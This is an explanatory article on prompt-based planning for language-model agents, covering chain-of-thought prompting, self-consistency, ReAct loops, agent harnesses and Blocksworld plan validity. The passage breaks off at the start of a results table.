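# Prompt-based planning for language-model agents: chain-of-thought, ReAct and their limits

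## How a language model can be made to plan by its prompt

Prompt-based planning uses a prompt to get a language model to work out a sequence of actions, and often to carry it out. It doesn't require retraining the model for the task or using a dedicated planning program to search for the answer. The two best-known methods appeared in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, and ReAct gets it to alternate written reasoning with actions and their results.

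### Text, context and prompts

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probabilities for the next token change to 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". A model's entire output is produced by repeating these steps, whether it is a one-word answer or a long computer program.

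The context is the text a language model reads before producing its next token. It includes the prompt, which a user or developer supplies, and everything added since, including the model's own output. Each token therefore changes the probabilities of later ones. For example, once a model has written "move the red block first", it is more likely to continue with text about the red block. This is why writing out steps before answering can affect the answer.

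A prompt can steer the model with instructions, exemplars (worked examples for the model to imitate), or both. A prompt with instructions but no exemplars is zero-shot, and one with several exemplars is few-shot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured the difference on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers in the network that are adjusted during training). On a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one exemplar, and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt, which typically held 10 to 100 exemplars in their experiments. The parameters stayed the same throughout. GPT-3 is long out of date, but prompting still shifts the model's probabilities by changing the context, without changing the parameters.

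The exemplars' contribution is less obvious. Jurafsky and Martin think exemplars mostly show the model the task and the answer format, since those with wrong answers can still improve results.

### What counts as a plan

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, defines a plan strictly enough for a program to check whether it is right. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, an initial state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G* and a transition function γ. The function γ(*s*, *a*) gives the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, and is undefined if the action is impossible in that state. An action's preconditions are the conditions a state must meet for the action to be possible.

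A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. It is valid if each action *a*ᵢ is possible in state *s*ᵢ₋₁, producing the next state *s*ᵢ = γ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), and if the final state *s*ₙ is a goal state.

The usual toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time onto a table or other blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with four actions. A block is "clear" when no other block sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

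| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

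Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, A and B stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
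| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C; A is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B and B is on C, as the goal requires |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

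A plan that tries to achieve "A on B" first also begins by putting C on the table in two steps. It then picks up A, stacks A on B, picks up B and stacks B on C. The plan reads well and covers both halves of the goal, but step 5 violates a precondition because B is not clear while A is on it. That makes the plan invalid whatever comes afterwards. If the plan had stopped after step 4, every action in it would have been possible, but it would still have been invalid because B would not be on C. Planning programs of the early 1970s that finished one sub-goal before turning to the next had trouble with this same arrangement of blocks.

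A classical planner finds the right order of actions by search. It can generate every state within one action of the start, then every state within two, and so on until it reaches a goal state. The search is trivial with three blocks because there are only 22 states, 13 with an empty hand and 9 with a block in it. The number of states grows very quickly as blocks are added, and much of the work in automated planning goes into avoiding searching most of them.

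Checking a finished plan is far easier than producing one, since it takes one pass through the actions. Valmeekam and colleagues used a plan-checking program, or validator, called VAL on plans by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One plan began by unstacking a red block that had a yellow block on top of it. VAL reported the step, the action and the unmet precondition, which was that the red block must be clear.

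### Agents and the harness

A list of actions has no effect until an agent carries it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues follow a long tradition in defining an agent as a function from its history to its next action. The history consists of the calls the agent has made to its environment and the observations it received in return. It excludes any reasoning the model writes for its own use, because the environment contributed nothing to that reasoning.

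Under the definition, planning is either offline or online. In offline planning, the system writes the whole plan before acting, with the task description as its only input from the environment. For the three-block problem, a model would write all six lines at once. In online planning, the system picks actions while acting and observing. The model writes "unstack C from A", a simulator carries out the action and returns a response, and the model writes its next action with that response in its context.

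Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an online agent with enough calls to the environment can do at least as well as an offline planner. The agent can ask for the task description, work out a complete plan as an offline planner would, and then perform the plan one action at a time. So if an agent does worse online than the same model does offline, the shortfall comes from the agent rather than the environment.

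A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program, called the harness, has to send it the context, run the actions it writes and return the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for an agent harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools for perceiving and changing an environment, and manage what enters and leaves the context. It must also have at least one means of control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, such as a hard limit or an independent check.

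In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness puts together a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. The context grows with every round and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set size.

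The order of work comes from the model and the text in its context. The code in this loop would run just the same if the model edited the README without reading it first.

### The prompt in place of a program

In a conventional program, the programmer writes the control flow, which is the set of rules that decide which step runs next, which steps repeat and when the run stops. The central idea of prompt-based planning is that a prompt can replace much of this control flow and some of what a planning algorithm does.

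Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, make this idea precise by comparing it to production systems, an old technique in artificial intelligence. A production is a rule with a precondition and an action. A thermostat might have the rule "if the temperature is below 70 °F and the furnace is off, turn the furnace on." A set of such rules determines only which actions are possible. To turn the rules into an algorithm, a designer has to add control flow, such as an order of priority for when several rules apply.

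Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a production system with probabilities. It takes a text *X* and turns it into *X Y*, where *Y* is a continuation. The model's parameters give each possible continuation a probability that depends on *X*, so editing the prompt changes which continuations take priority. Sumers and colleagues call this "prompt engineering as control flow", and they write prompting methods as chains of productions. With *Q* for a question and *A* for an answer, zero-shot prompting is the single step *Q* → *Q A*. Few-shot prompting first adds example questions and answers, turning *Q* into *Q*₁ *A*₁ *Q*₂ *A*₂ *Q*, before the model adds its answer. In self-critique, the model answers, writes a criticism *C* and answers again, which gives *Q* → *Q A* → *Q A C* → *Q A C A*.

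Sumers and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Anyone can read the thermostat's rule, but a model's priorities are stored in billions of parameters that nobody can read that way, so control flow set by a prompt is hard to analyse.

Systems differ in how much of the control flow the prompt determines. In the self-critique chain, a programmer usually fixes the order of the calls beforehand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which code sets the path and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Even in agents, developers often leave some control to the code, such as a maximum number of rounds.

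There is direct evidence that prose instructions can replace much of a harness's code. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) took harnesses whose policy, such as the stages of a run, when to check the work and when to stop, was written in code. They rewrote the policy in plain language and gave it to GPT-5.4 mini as ordinary instructions. On a benchmark of real software issues, the model solved 77% of the tasks with the prose policy, against 67% with the original code. The figures were 57.3% and 36% on command-line tasks, and 47.9% and 47.1% on tasks in a desktop environment. The command-line gap probably overstates the advantage of prose, because the coded harness there came from an automated search that used another model, Claude Opus 4.6. The prose runs also still relied on code, since they went through Codex's loop and Pan and colleagues deliberately left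 exact operations such as running tests in code.

A prompt can also ask for different amounts of visible planning. Sypherd (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, distinguishes implicit planning, in which the model repeatedly produces the next step without writing out a plan, from explicit planning, in which it writes a plan of several steps and then follows it. Implicit planning suits environments that change or that the agent can see only in part, such as a website. It relies on the hope that the model keeps to some internal plan, which may not appear in the text. Sypherd also calls planning implicit when the model writes a plan and follows it within a single response. The model cannot use feedback from the environment to correct such a plan partway through, and Sypherd advises against this method for complex tasks.

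This distinction is independent of the one between offline and online planning. An online agent can write a plan before its first action, and in Codex the model can use the `update_plan` tool to record a plan and revise it as it works.

In the three-block problem, the difference appears at step 3. With C on the table, "pick up A" is a possible action and looks like progress. An agent that produces one action at a time may pick up A, stack it on B, and notice the problem only when it needs to move B. It can recover by taking A off again, but then needs ten actions instead of six. A model that writes the whole plan first may notice the conflict while writing, when fixing it takes only some extra text, before any blocks have moved.

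## Chain-of-thought prompting: writing the steps before the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced chain-of-thought prompting by changing the exemplars in a few-shot prompt. An ordinary exemplar pairs an input with an output. Theirs put a chain of thought, the intermediate steps, between the two, as in these shortened examples:

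| Input | Chain of thought | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | 11 |
| A user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. | The user wants to eat something other than fruit. An energy bar isn't a fruit, so the robot should bring that. | find(energy bar), pick(energy bar), find(user), put(energy bar), done() |

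The question for the model to answer comes after the exemplars. In the paper's best-known example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many apples the cafeteria has now. When the tennis-ball exemplar gave only the question and the answer, the model answered 27. When the exemplar included the steps, the model imitated them, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

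In the robot exemplar, the output is an offline plan, which the model writes in full before the robot moves. The prompt for these tasks lists 5 locations, 16 objects and the commands the robot accepts. On a test set of 120 instructions, chains of thought raised the share of correct plans by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 80.8% to 91.7%, or about 13 more correct plans. But the plans are simple. Nearly all the exemplars follow the same pattern of finding an object, picking it up, finding a place and putting it down. The chain of thought mostly helps the model choose the object, and the order of the actions hardly varies. The three-block problem is harder because its difficulty lies entirely in ordering the actions.

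### The answer as a sum over chains

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe the method in terms of probability. Let *x* be the prompt, including its exemplars, *z* a chain of thought and *y* an answer. The model first samples a chain and then samples an answer with that chain in its context. The probability of an answer is therefore

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

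where the sum runs over every possible chain *z*. Each chain contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the answer *y*.

Suppose that on the apples question the model has a 70% chance of writing a chain that reaches "3 + 6", and that it then answers 9 with probability 0.95. The other 30% of the time, the chain goes wrong and the model answers 9 with probability only 0.05. The total probability of answering 9 is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Exemplars with worked steps make good chains more likely, which helps because a good chain leaves only a small calculation for the end.

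There are far too many possible chains for any program to add up all their contributions. Wei and colleagues in effect used a single chain in place of the sum. They had the model produce it by always taking the most probable next token, and they used the answer that followed.

### Results on word problems in 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for almost all their arithmetic tests. They tried five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The hardest test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems that take several steps. These are the shares each model solved:

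| Model | Parameters | Standard exemplars | With chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions. PaLM and Codex beat that score with eight exemplars and no extra training. These models are now out of date, but the results showed that a prompt alone could make this much difference.

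Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. That threshold is rough, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score with the method. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with chains of thought, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't make sense. Larger models misunderstood problems less often. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

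The gain also depended on the problem. On problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with one. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. One-step problems have few intermediate steps to write down, and these models already solved most of them without a chain.

The wording of the steps mattered more on some tasks than others. Three of the paper's co-authors each wrote chains for the same arithmetic exemplars, and all three versions beat standard prompting. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, LaMDA's accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the chains. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

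### What the ablations rule out

A chain of thought contains equations, gives the model more tokens to process before answering, and brings up relevant facts. Any of these could explain why it helps. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations with three ablations, experiments that keep one part of a method and remove the rest. The arithmetic figures below are for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, and the robot-planning figures are for the largest PaLM.

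| What the model writes | GSM8K | ASDiv (simpler word problems) | Robot plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 80.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 74.2% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 38.6% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 91.7% |

**Equation only.** Prompting the model to write only an equation before the answer tests whether the benefit comes from having an equation to evaluate. This didn't help at all on GSM8K, but it gave nearly the whole benefit on ASDiv, presumably because those problems translate easily into equations. The words matter when the hard part is working out what to calculate. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA could write only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter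 of the minutes instead of the points, and answered 6. (The faulty equation comes to 9, which is the right answer by coincidence.) With a chain of thought, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total.

A model runs once for every token it writes, so longer outputs give it more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone would improve scores, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. The scores stayed close to those for answering directly, and on robot plans they were lower. Extra tokens without meaningful content didn't help these models.

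**Reasoning after the answer.** Most of the benefit disappeared when the exemplars gave the answer before the worked steps. If the steps only reminded the model of useful knowledge, the order shouldn't matter. A model can't use text it hasn't written yet, so the steps can affect the answer only if they come first. Robot plans kept a small gain, 83.3% against 80.8%, but that is a difference of only three plans on a test set of 120 instructions.

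Exemplars with incorrect steps can still improve results, according to earlier experiments cited by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They take this as a sign that the form of the exemplars matters at least as much as their content. The exemplars get the model to write its own steps, and those are the steps that help with a new problem.

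### Why written steps add computation

The theory behind the method starts from how transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all language models, produce a token. A transformer passes the context through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from many places in the text at once, so the network is good at work it can do in parallel. It is worse at long calculations where each step needs the previous step's result, because the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass.

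Writing a step down gets around this limit. The model produces an intermediate result at its last layer, adds it to the context as a token, and reads it at its first layer on the next pass, so it can use all its layers again. Li and colleagues prove that *T* written steps are enough for any calculation made of *T* simple logical operations. In their construction, the model performs one operation per step by looking up the two earlier results it needs, combining them and writing down the new result.

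Researchers tested whether written steps help by training small transformers on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements of five items. This is like tracking a ball under one of five cups as someone shuffles them, since the ball's position depends on all the earlier swaps. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. With written steps, they could solve the task.

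The models that wrote steps may have done better only because their training data included the intermediate results. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another set of models to predict the same results without being able to read them back. On tasks that are hard to do in parallel, these models did worse than the ones that wrote steps, especially when they had few layers. So the advantage came at least partly from reading the results back.

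How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it can write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of length *n*:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
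| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as following changes among a fixed set of states |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems in the class P, which ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

A transformer with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any computer program, according to the review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

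The row for about *n* steps applies to planning because a finite-state machine can follow a plan through the 22 states of the three-block problem. A model that writes the new state after each action can therefore, in principle, do enough computation to check the plan.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. They use simplified transformers, and the claim that transformers cannot solve some problems without written steps depends on widely believed but unproved conjectures about computation.

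The theory also explains why dots didn't help in 2022. Li and colleagues note that the model has to write an intermediate result back into the context to build on it, and a row of dots doesn't record one. Dots can still let a model do more computation in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) finds that meaningless tokens can match chains of thought on certain tasks, but argues that they can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

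Recent models benefit a little from such filler, even without training for it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, and 90.6% when it could write out its reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internals of another model and found that its processing over filler resembled one ordinary pass spread across more positions, rather than a step-by-step derivation. The 2022 conclusion that extra tokens alone do nothing no longer holds for every model, but written steps still account for most of the improvement.

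### "Let's think step by step"

If exemplars mainly get the model to write steps, an instruction might do the same job. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested this with the sentence "Let's think step by step." Their method calls the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence, and the model continues with a chain of thought.
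2. The second prompt contains all of that text plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it.

The second call is there because, without exemplars showing the format, the model might not state its answer in a form a program can find. Here the prompt gets the model to reason, but ordinary code still sets the order of the two calls.

On a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the results were:

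| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight exemplars without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore improved accuracy far more than adding eight ordinary examples, and on GSM8K it came fairly close to eight examples with steps. Evidently, the model could already write useful steps and only had to be prompted to do so.

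The choice of words had a large effect. On MultiArith, starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, while "Let's think" gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, both close to the score for the question alone. Unrelated exemplars didn't help much either. When the exemplars showed worked steps for questions from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model solved only 27.0% of the MultiArith problems.

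Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt didn't help with questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3% when the answer was extracted with the phrase "The answer is". A less plain extraction phrase caused an apparent rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. Kojima and colleagues also found that the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing unnecessary steps and changed its answer to a wrong one.

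All these tests used models that had to be prompted to reason. Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, so the results don't show whether the sentence would help them.

### Mistakes in the chains

Accuracy figures measure only the final answers. To check the steps, Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA's chains on GSM8K, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones.

Nearly all of the 50 right answers came from sound reasoning. The number that were right by luck is given as two in the paper's main text and one in its appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number left, without doing the subtraction. Lucky answers are rare on GSM8K because the answer can be any number. Wei and colleagues warn that they are much more common on multiple-choice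 and yes-or-no questions.

They sorted the 50 wrong answers by what it would take to correct the chain:

| What was wrong | Chains |
|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic | 4 |
| A wrong number in an otherwise correct chain | 8 |
| One missing step | 11 |
| Larger errors, mostly misunderstandings of the problem | 27 |

Almost half the failed chains needed only a small correction, but arithmetic errors alone rarely caused the failure. This is consistent with another test, in which using a Python program to recalculate the equations in each chain raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

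LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the problems, and the 50 right answers were sampled from those, so the mostly sound reasoning behind them doesn't show that LaMDA reasons reliably. Correct steps also don't prove faithfulness, meaning that the model relied on those steps to reach its answer.

### Self-consistency

One bad step can make a chain fail. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reduced this risk by sampling many chains for the same question and taking the most common answer. Their method, self-consistency, keeps the prompt the same. Each run can produce a different chain because the program samples each token instead of always taking the most probable one.

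Suppose a model writes five chains for the apples question:

| Chain | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 23 + 6 = 29; 29 − 20 = 19 (arithmetic error) | 19 |
| 3 | 23 + 6 = 29; 29 − 20 = 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 23 − 20 = 3 (leaves out the 6 new apples) | 3 |
| 5 | 23 + 20 + 6 = 49 (adds the apples used for lunch) | 49 |

The answer 9 wins with two votes, although three of the five chains are wrong, because each wrong chain gives a different answer. The two correct chains reach 9 by different routes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can still produce the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting doesn't help when many chains share a mistake. If chains 2 and 5 had also left out the new apples, the answer 3 would have won by three votes to two.

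Self-consistency samples several chains instead of relying on one. The share of sampled chains that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability, the sum over chains in the earlier formula.

With 40 chains per question, self-consistency raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a Codex model from 60.1% to 78.0%. It also took about 40 times as much computation per question. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting chains by the probability the model gave them, adjusted for length, but this scored 74.1%, no better than counting every chain equally. The model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong chains, so the weights did little to separate them.

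Self-consistency needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two valid plans can reach the same goal through different actions, and counting identical texts would split the vote between them. Wang and colleagues suggest the method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to measure whether two outputs agree.

### Planning without feedback

The main weakness of a chain of thought for planning is that it draws only on the prompt and the model's parameters. The model can reread its steps and sometimes correct them, but it can't detect whether an action worked or whether the situation has changed.

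An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows. In one problem that LaMDA got wrong, Jill coaches cheerleading 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, at $30 an hour. The model multiplied 15 by 30 instead of by 50, wrote that she coached for 450 hours, and then used that figure to calculate her salary. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right and the model never corrected a mistake, all 20 steps in a 20-step chain would be right only about 36% of the time.

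Accuracy fell on longer inputs even in a very simple task. Wei and colleagues asked the largest PaLM to join the last letters of the words in a name, giving it exemplars that used only two-word names. It was right almost every time on names with two words, 94.8% of the time with three and 63.0% with four.

In Blocksworld, one false statement about the state can spoil a plan in the same way. If the model writes that B is clear while A is still sitting on it, "pick up B" looks like a reasonable next action, and every later step depends on the hand holding B. Self-consistency may outvote an occasional slip. But if someone has moved a block since the prompt was written, all 40 chains start from the same outdated description and may well converge on a plan that no longer works.

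In one robot test, a user asked for a drink other than Coke, and the largest PaLM planned to find a Sprite, pick it up and bring it to the user. Sprite was not among the 16 objects listed in the prompt. A robot following the plan would have failed to find the Sprite at the first action, after the model had already written the rest of the plan.

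## The ReAct loop: think, act, observe

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) deals with surprises such as the missing Sprite by prompting a model to alternate reasoning with actions, and to read the result of each action before writing more. The name combines "reason" and "act". A ReAct run consists of thoughts, which are text that changes only the context; actions, which are commands to the environment; and observations, which are the environment's replies. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

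### Adding language to the set of actions

Take an agent that writes no thoughts. At step *t* it receives an observation *o*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ from *A*, the set of actions the environment accepts. It picks according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives each action a probability that depends on the context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

An agent that doesn't write out thoughts has to choose each action directly from its context, which is hard when the right action takes a lot of reasoning to work out. In one example from the ReAct paper, such an agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink, although an observation in its context showed that the sink didn't contain one.

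ReAct enlarges the set of actions from *A* to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the agent picks something from *L*, it has written a thought. A thought *â*ₜ leaves the environment as it was and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ).

The next action then depends on the thought as well as on everything before it. A chain of thought affects an answer in the same way, but in ReAct new observations can arrive between thoughts.

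Since *L* is unlimited, an agent learning from scratch would have little chance of discovering which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used the largest PaLM model, which had already learned a great deal about language, and kept its parameters fixed. They prompted it with one to six exemplars, depending on the task. Each exemplar was a complete trajectory written by a person who solved a task and typed their thoughts alongside their actions.

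### The loop as a program

The harness for this method can be very short:

```
context = instructions + exemplars + task
repeat up to the step limit:
    text = model(context), cut off before "Observation:"
    thought, action = parse(text)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return "no answer"
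```

The cut-off in the third line is needed because the exemplars contain observations, which the model imitates. Without it, the model would make up a reply from the environment and continue from there. LangChain, a library for building agents, prevents this by stopping the model as soon as it starts a new line with "Observation:". The same code looks for an action written as a name followed by an argument in square brackets, and raises an error if it can't find one.

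*Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) describes a slightly different harness, for tasks in which the model doesn't write a thought before every action. It keeps only the first line of the model's output, which is either a thought or an action. If the line contains "think:", the harness adds the reply "OK." to the context and calls the model again. Otherwise it sends the line to the environment and adds its reply to the context. The run ends when the environment reports success or after 50 steps.

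### A thought before every action

For answering questions, Yao and colleagues used dense thoughts, meaning that the model writes one at every step. They tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. The model saw only the question and had three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page.
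- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ends the run.

Yao and colleagues deliberately chose tools much weaker than the search engines of the time, so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page.

One of their exemplars asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

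| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look for it on the page. | lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions. |
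| 4 | The one in the United States is needed. | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That answers the question. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The first thought is only a loose plan, because the agent couldn't have filled in "High Plains" before step 2. The third search then turns up an ambiguity that the plan didn't cover, and the agent deals with it in the fourth thought. With chain-of-thought alone, the model would have had to recall all these facts from its parameters.

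### Thoughts only where they help

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated home. A game can have more than 50 locations and can take an expert more than 50 steps to finish. Most of the actions are routine, so they used sparse thoughts. The exemplars include thoughts only at important points, and the model determines when to write one.

In one game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM's first thought divided the task into finding a knife, cleaning it in the sink and putting it on the countertop, and its second listed likely places to find one. It then checked six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops before finding a knife. Six of the cabinets and drawers were closed, and it did not open them. After that it wrote a short thought each time the sub-goal changed, first that it had found the knife and should take it, then that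 it had taken the knife and should go to the sink, and finally that it had cleaned the knife and should go to the countertop. The run took 16 actions and 5 thoughts.

With a prompt that contained only actions, the same model found the knife much sooner, on the second countertop it visited. It picked up the knife, went back to the first countertop and tried to clean the knife "with sinkbasin 1". The model had to be at the sink to do this, so the game replied "Nothing happens." It never went there, and kept moving between the three countertops and repeating the same failed commands until the end of the record. The game's reply didn't explain the failure, and without thoughts, the context didn't state the next sub-goal.

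Across the tasks, the exemplars demonstrate several uses for a thought:

| Use | Example from the exemplars or runs |
|---|---|
| Dividing a goal into steps | Find a lettuce, clean it in the sink, then put it on the dining table. |
| Bringing in everyday knowledge | A lettuce is probably in the fridge or on the dining table. |
| Picking out what an observation contains or lacks | The paragraph on Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, doesn't say who he is named after. |
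| Keeping track of progress | The knife is clean, so the countertop is next. |
| Recovering from a failed action | There is no page under this name, so try the film with the same title. |
| Drawing a conclusion | 1844 is earlier than 1989, so *Arthur's Magazine* started first. |

### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts they made by deleting parts of the same exemplars. Removing the actions and observations left ordinary chains of thought. Removing the thoughts left an action-only prompt, and removing everything but the question and answer left a standard prompt. Besides HotpotQA, they used FEVER, in which the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to decide. On HotpotQA, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the official one exactly. All these results are for the largest PaLM model.

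| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
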